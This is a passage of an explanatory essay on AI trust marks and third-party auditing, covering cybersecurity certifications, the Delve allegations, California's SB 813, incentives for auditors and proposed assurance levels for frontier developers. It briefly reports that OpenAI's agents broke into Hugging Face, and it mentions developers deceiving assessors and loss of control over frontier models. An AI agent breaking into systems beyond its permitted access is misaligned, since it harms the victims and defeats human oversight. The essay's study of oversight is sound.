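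Even a genuine certificate could provide little assurance. In 2002 Microsoft obtained one for Windows 2000 against a security profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, an assumption that fit the internet poorly.

AI developers also choose and pay their ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, so they can shop around in the same way. The Windows case may be the closer parallel for chatbots, because many people try to make them misbehave. An assessor who tests a model only with cooperative users will certify it for conditions it won't face in use. Common Criteria is stricter than most AI schemes in one respect, because a government body reviews each evaluation. But it certifies a fixed version of a product, so frequent model updates would cause the same problem as under Malta's scheme.

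### Cyber Essentials and the US Cyber Trust Mark

Britain's Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, requires much less, and the case that it works is stronger. It covers five basic precautions: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over user accounts and protection against malware. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the company's answers to a questionnaire. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

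Researchers at Lancaster University checked the five precautions against 200 known vulnerabilities and found that they would wholly or partly block attacks using nearly all of those vulnerabilities. The study assessed the precautions on paper and did not examine how certified firms behave. The British government also reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. That gap is encouraging, but careful firms are more likely to seek the certificate and would probably have made fewer claims than other firms even without it.

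Few UK firms have a Cyber Essentials certificate. Certifiers issue tens of thousands a year, but the UK has more than five million businesses, and in the government's 2025 survey about 3% of businesses said they followed the scheme. Some government contracts require the certificate, which has created steadier demand than consumer interest did for most AI marks.

Cyber Essentials works, to the extent it does, because most ordinary attacks exploit a few known mistakes. Some AI failures also come from known mistakes, such as failing to restrict what an agent can access, and a mark with a short list of requirements covering those would be worth having. But nobody has a similarly short list of precautions that would prevent most biased decisions, let alone loss of control over a frontier model.

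The US Cyber Trust Mark shows how a voluntary label can stall before anyone can judge whether it works. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted in March 2024 to create the label for smart home devices such as cameras and baby monitors. Accredited laboratories would test the products, and buyers could scan a code for details such as how long security updates would last. The FCC made the testing company UL Solutions lead administrator, then investigated its ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any labelled product had reached the shops, and the programme needed a new administrator. An AI mark would also depend on political support, and its founders would have to settle much harder technical questions than whether a camera has a default password.

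### The allegations against Delve

The most recent case concerns certificates that AI companies use. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Both are voluntary, but large customers often refuse to buy software from a company that has neither. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold a platform that it said would use AI to prepare companies for these audits in days.

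In March 2026 an anonymous client accused the compliance platform Delve of fraud. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the platform gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, standard risk assessments and accounts of security exercises, all of which they could accept with a click. Delve also allegedly published a page advertising a client's security measures before the client had done any work. The most serious allegation was that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and willing audit firms signed them. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis of leaked documents found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 reports of the more demanding type contained the same auditor's conclusion, with the same word missing.

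Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company issues no audit reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls, and that clients may choose their own auditors. It describes the pre-filled documents as templates for clients to revise, and says that similar wording is expected when everyone follows the same standard. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the chief executive, Kaushik, later alleged that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences and stolen data for a smear campaign. He also conceded that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and announced that it was dropping some audit firms, halting automation that touched the audits and offering clients free re-audits. Those steps suggest real problems with the audits but are not an admission of fabrication.

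The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. In May, Chio stressed in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that the allegations remained unproven, and no court or regulator is known to have upheld them since. The AICPA has said it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and will act against any members who broke professional standards.

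The institute has also tightened its checks on auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several of a firm's reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits do not meet professional standards. This guidance does not mention Delve either, but it limits the defence that similar reports are normal. A shared standard can explain similar wording, but not why hundreds of different companies would face the same risks.

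A client who received one of these reports was unlikely to notice anything wrong, because the repetition was visible only to someone who compared hundreds of them. Audit reports on AI companies are usually confidential too, so a customer who receives one has nothing to compare it with. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors answer to accreditation bodies rather than the AICPA, so the new checks on accountants will not cover most of them.

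## What would make an AI mark credible, and who should award it?

A company that wants a trust mark usually chooses the certifier, pays it and supplies most of the evidence, and may also help write the criteria. Critics warn that this leads to regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. This can happen without bribery, because a certifier that loses a client whenever it refuses a certificate has a reason to go easy on doubtful applicants. TRUSTe had an especially strong reason to do so because it earned a fee only from the sites it approved.

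### California's SB 813

California's lawmakers spent about 18 months on a bill that raised this problem unusually clearly. The March 2025 version of SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, explains that if certified AI injured someone, the defendant would have a defence against the claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

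Fathom, the group that sponsored and promoted the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence, including their boards and funding, and sent the results to the Attorney General.

The committee's main objection was that immunity weakens the incentive to take care. In its example, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for faults, since knowing about them might help prove intent. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

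Supporters saw the legal protection as the reward that would attract companies. Academics and civil society experts wrote to the committee that conventional agencies struggle to keep up with AI, and that the scheme would encourage developers to meet up-to-date requirements. Few developers applied for earlier marks, which supports the case for a reward. But the Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts can already count compliance with good standards in a company's favour. If so, immunity would add the most protection for developers whose certifiers set poor standards.

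McNerney agreed in April 2025 to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Later amendments removed the presumption too. By June 2026 the bill proposed a state commission to write a minimum and an advanced standard, but amendments in August removed the commission and both standards.

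SB 813 became law in September 2026 without granting immunity or creating a presumption. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court its audit, but the injured person has no extra burden of proof.

A California law requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the state will vouch for the assessors without endorsing any AI system or awarding a mark. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

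The scheme could still be captured in some ways. An IVO may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as payment does not depend on the result. This rules out TRUSTe's arrangement, but an assessor may still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. Prospective IVOs also propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors can expose one another's self-serving arguments, but they all gain from requirements that cost little to meet.

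The software industry still opposed the bill to the end. The Business Software Alliance's letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (August 2026) called state designation premature because lawmakers had not decided which uses of AI needed outside checks. It objected that an IVO would need no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. The group, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also feared that courts would treat the lack of an audit as a sign of negligence, which would make voluntary audits compulsory in practice.

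The complaint about qualifications is strong, since a state designation will impress buyers even if it is easy to get. The 2025 lobbying also complicates the usual account of capture, because a prospective certifier had the clearest conflict of interest, while trade groups for the companies it would certify opposed the bill.

### Changing who pays

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Heavily polluting plants already had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Competition had pushed fees below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

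The researchers put half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

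Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the gap persisted when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. False reports continued even though Gujarat had already adopted several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and a cheating auditor could lose its licence.

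The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show whether central payment would work without the repeat readings. Those readings are the hardest part to apply to AI, because assessors have no agreed measure of qualities such as fairness.

Rechecks are also less likely to catch falsified work when there are few reports to check. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat, the chance that technicians check at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For an assessor who files only two reports on frontier developers, both falsified, the same chance of a repeat gives 36%. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI scheme would have to recheck a much larger share of the work.

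Someone must also fund the central pool. A plant in Gujarat could not refuse its assigned auditor, but an AI company that dislikes its assessor can drop a voluntary mark and buy a different one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists possible payers other than the assessed company, including insurers, regulators and business customers. Insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they may care less about harms that never lead to a claim, such as a biased decision the victim cannot detect. The paper recommends no single payment model and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. California's law, passed that September, still lets the assessed company pay.

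### Checking the checkers

Certifiers can now seek accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits. ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for their competence, supplements the general rules for bodies that certify management systems with requirements specific to AI. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service granted the first UK accreditation for this work in January 2026, just over two years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared.

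An accredited certifier has to satisfy an outside body that its auditors understand AI and that it manages conflicts of interest. This should remove some incompetent certifiers and make invented audits riskier. But certifiers will probably pass the cost of accreditation on to applicants, making certificates harder for small vendors to afford. The client also still pays the certifier, and the certificate still covers the company's management, not its models.

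The UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and the companies behind them, prioritised certifying individual professionals over accrediting the firms that employ them. An accreditor needs settled standards to judge a firm against, and most kinds of AI assurance had none, though management-system audits did. A profession can start with less, such as a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills.

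Certifying individual assessors also gives them something personal to lose. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial auditing produces better results when lead auditors must sign their findings. But training a profession takes years, and a qualified assessor can still work for a firm that depends on one large client. The allegations against Delve concerned licensed auditors, so if the allegations are true, a professional licence was not a sufficient safeguard.

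### Changing what assessors examine

Assessors who collect their own evidence can catch a company whose documents describe tests it never ran. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, interview staff about how decisions are really made, and use statistical "signatures" to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The company would have to give assessors access to valuable secrets, which requires secure facilities and legal agreements.

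The same paper proposes keeping a certificate current by checking faster-changing things more often. Assessors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor a model's behaviour automatically in between. The certificate would lapse or drop a grade when an important assumption behind it stopped being true.

This suits AI much better than a three-year seal. Deciding which changes are important is still an unsolved problem, because small updates can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are easy to miss. If every update triggers a review, developers will avoid the mark, but a loose rule will leave outdated certificates in force. Frequent checking also does not help when the criteria measure the wrong thing.

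Certifying AI for one use at a time addresses the criteria more directly. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle et al., 2025) reports a finance pilot of this approach. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, tested such a scheme on automated lending at ATB Financial, a Canadian bank. According to ION Analytics' *First independent certification of responsible AI launches*, the accounting firm EY carried out the assessment and the Standards Council of Canada oversaw it. Assessors give each question a maturity score from 0 to 5, then combine these into a score for each broad subject.

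A lending assessor can ask about the laws and customers that matter to lenders, which an assessor of "responsible AI" in general cannot. But every new use needs its own criteria and assessment, which adds to the cost. The pilot was also an easy test, because the RAI Institute chose ATB for being well prepared and had helped the bank prepare. Its success shows that the scheme can be carried out, but not that an assessor would turn away a bad lender.

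### Grades of assurance for frontier developers

A general-purpose model has too many uses to certify one by one. Brundage and colleagues propose examining a frontier developer as a whole company, including the models it uses only internally, and grading how much confidence the examination deserves on a scale of AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What assessors could still miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
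|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Elaborate deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

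The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments soon, and the paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

At Level 1, assessors largely take the developer's word about anything they cannot test through its ordinary interface. At Level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The developer can fund the assessment at both levels, but from Level 3 the money must come from someone else.

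The grades would stop a developer from passing off a three-week test as a thorough investigation, at least to readers who know the scale, but a shopper who sees "independently audited" may never ask which level. Qualified people are also scarce. The paper estimates that only a few hundred worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. Several of its co-authors know the work well but would also benefit from more of it, because they belong to organisations that could sell or carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom.

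METR's investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is for even a respected evaluator to be independent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. That is as much as a Level 1 audit might cost. METR used most of the credits to have AI agents read the enormous records. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the California Senate's website, adds that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

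OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account. METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. More revealingly, METR admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its own drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

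The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and the company gave METR more data after METR pointed out gaps, so there is no good reason to dismiss the investigation as captured. But METR needs access to do its work, and OpenAI has since chosen it as one of four organisations for its embedded assessments. Refusing fees doesn't remove that dependence. Public funding could pay for the computing, but only a legal right of access would let an evaluator publish without worrying about whether it will be invited back.

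### Should testing be compulsory?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for compulsory testing of frontier models in a June 2026 essay. He compares the models to aircraft and wants qualified third parties to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the essay at length.

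Anthropic's accompanying policy framework addresses some of the problems METR encountered. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and could publish criticism, subject to limits on confidential details. Government grants or pooled funds would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Anthropic would face these tests too, which makes the proposal more credible, though it can afford them far more easily than a new competitor.

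Other lawmakers have moved in the same direction. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization twice a year.

Making assessment compulsory prevents developers who expect to fail from opting out. It also makes it practical to assign assessors at random. But audits were already compulsory in Gujarat when auditors were filing false reports, so a legal duty to buy an audit can create a large market for bad ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that sudden demand could encourage auditors to rush out poor work, and that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might abandon products. A regulator that writes compulsory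 criteria can be captured too, and its mistakes will bind every developer.

The main argument for keeping assessment voluntary is that the methods are immature. The Business Software Alliance wants the law to require companies to manage risks and assess the impact of high-risk uses, but to leave outside audits optional and base them on international standards. TechNet, another trade group, told the Assembly committee that differing state schemes could impose incompatible requirements. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew the right tests and that the way to learn was to build prototypes.

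That argument is persuasive for the many ordinary uses of AI where criteria are still unsettled and mistakes can be corrected. It is weaker for frontier models, because a developer that declines a voluntary test can still release a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Internal risk assessments would also require outsiders to take the company's word again, which is the problem marks were supposed to solve.

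Governments can raise demand for voluntary marks without making them universal. The working-group report *Unlocking the power of AI* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024) recommends that governments set the basic objectives of AI certification and help create a market for it. Brundage and colleagues propose writing audits into public purchasing rules, with stricter ones for health and defence. Government contracts similarly created steady demand for Cyber Essentials. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost through higher prices, and a developer that sells nothing to the government could still go without a mark.

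A compulsory minimum and a voluntary mark can also work together. The June 2026 version of SB 813 had two standards that could serve as a model, although both were voluntary. A legal minimum would cover developers that would never apply for a mark, and a higher voluntary standard would let others compete to exceed the minimum. The voluntary mark would still need an assessor willing to fail a paying client.
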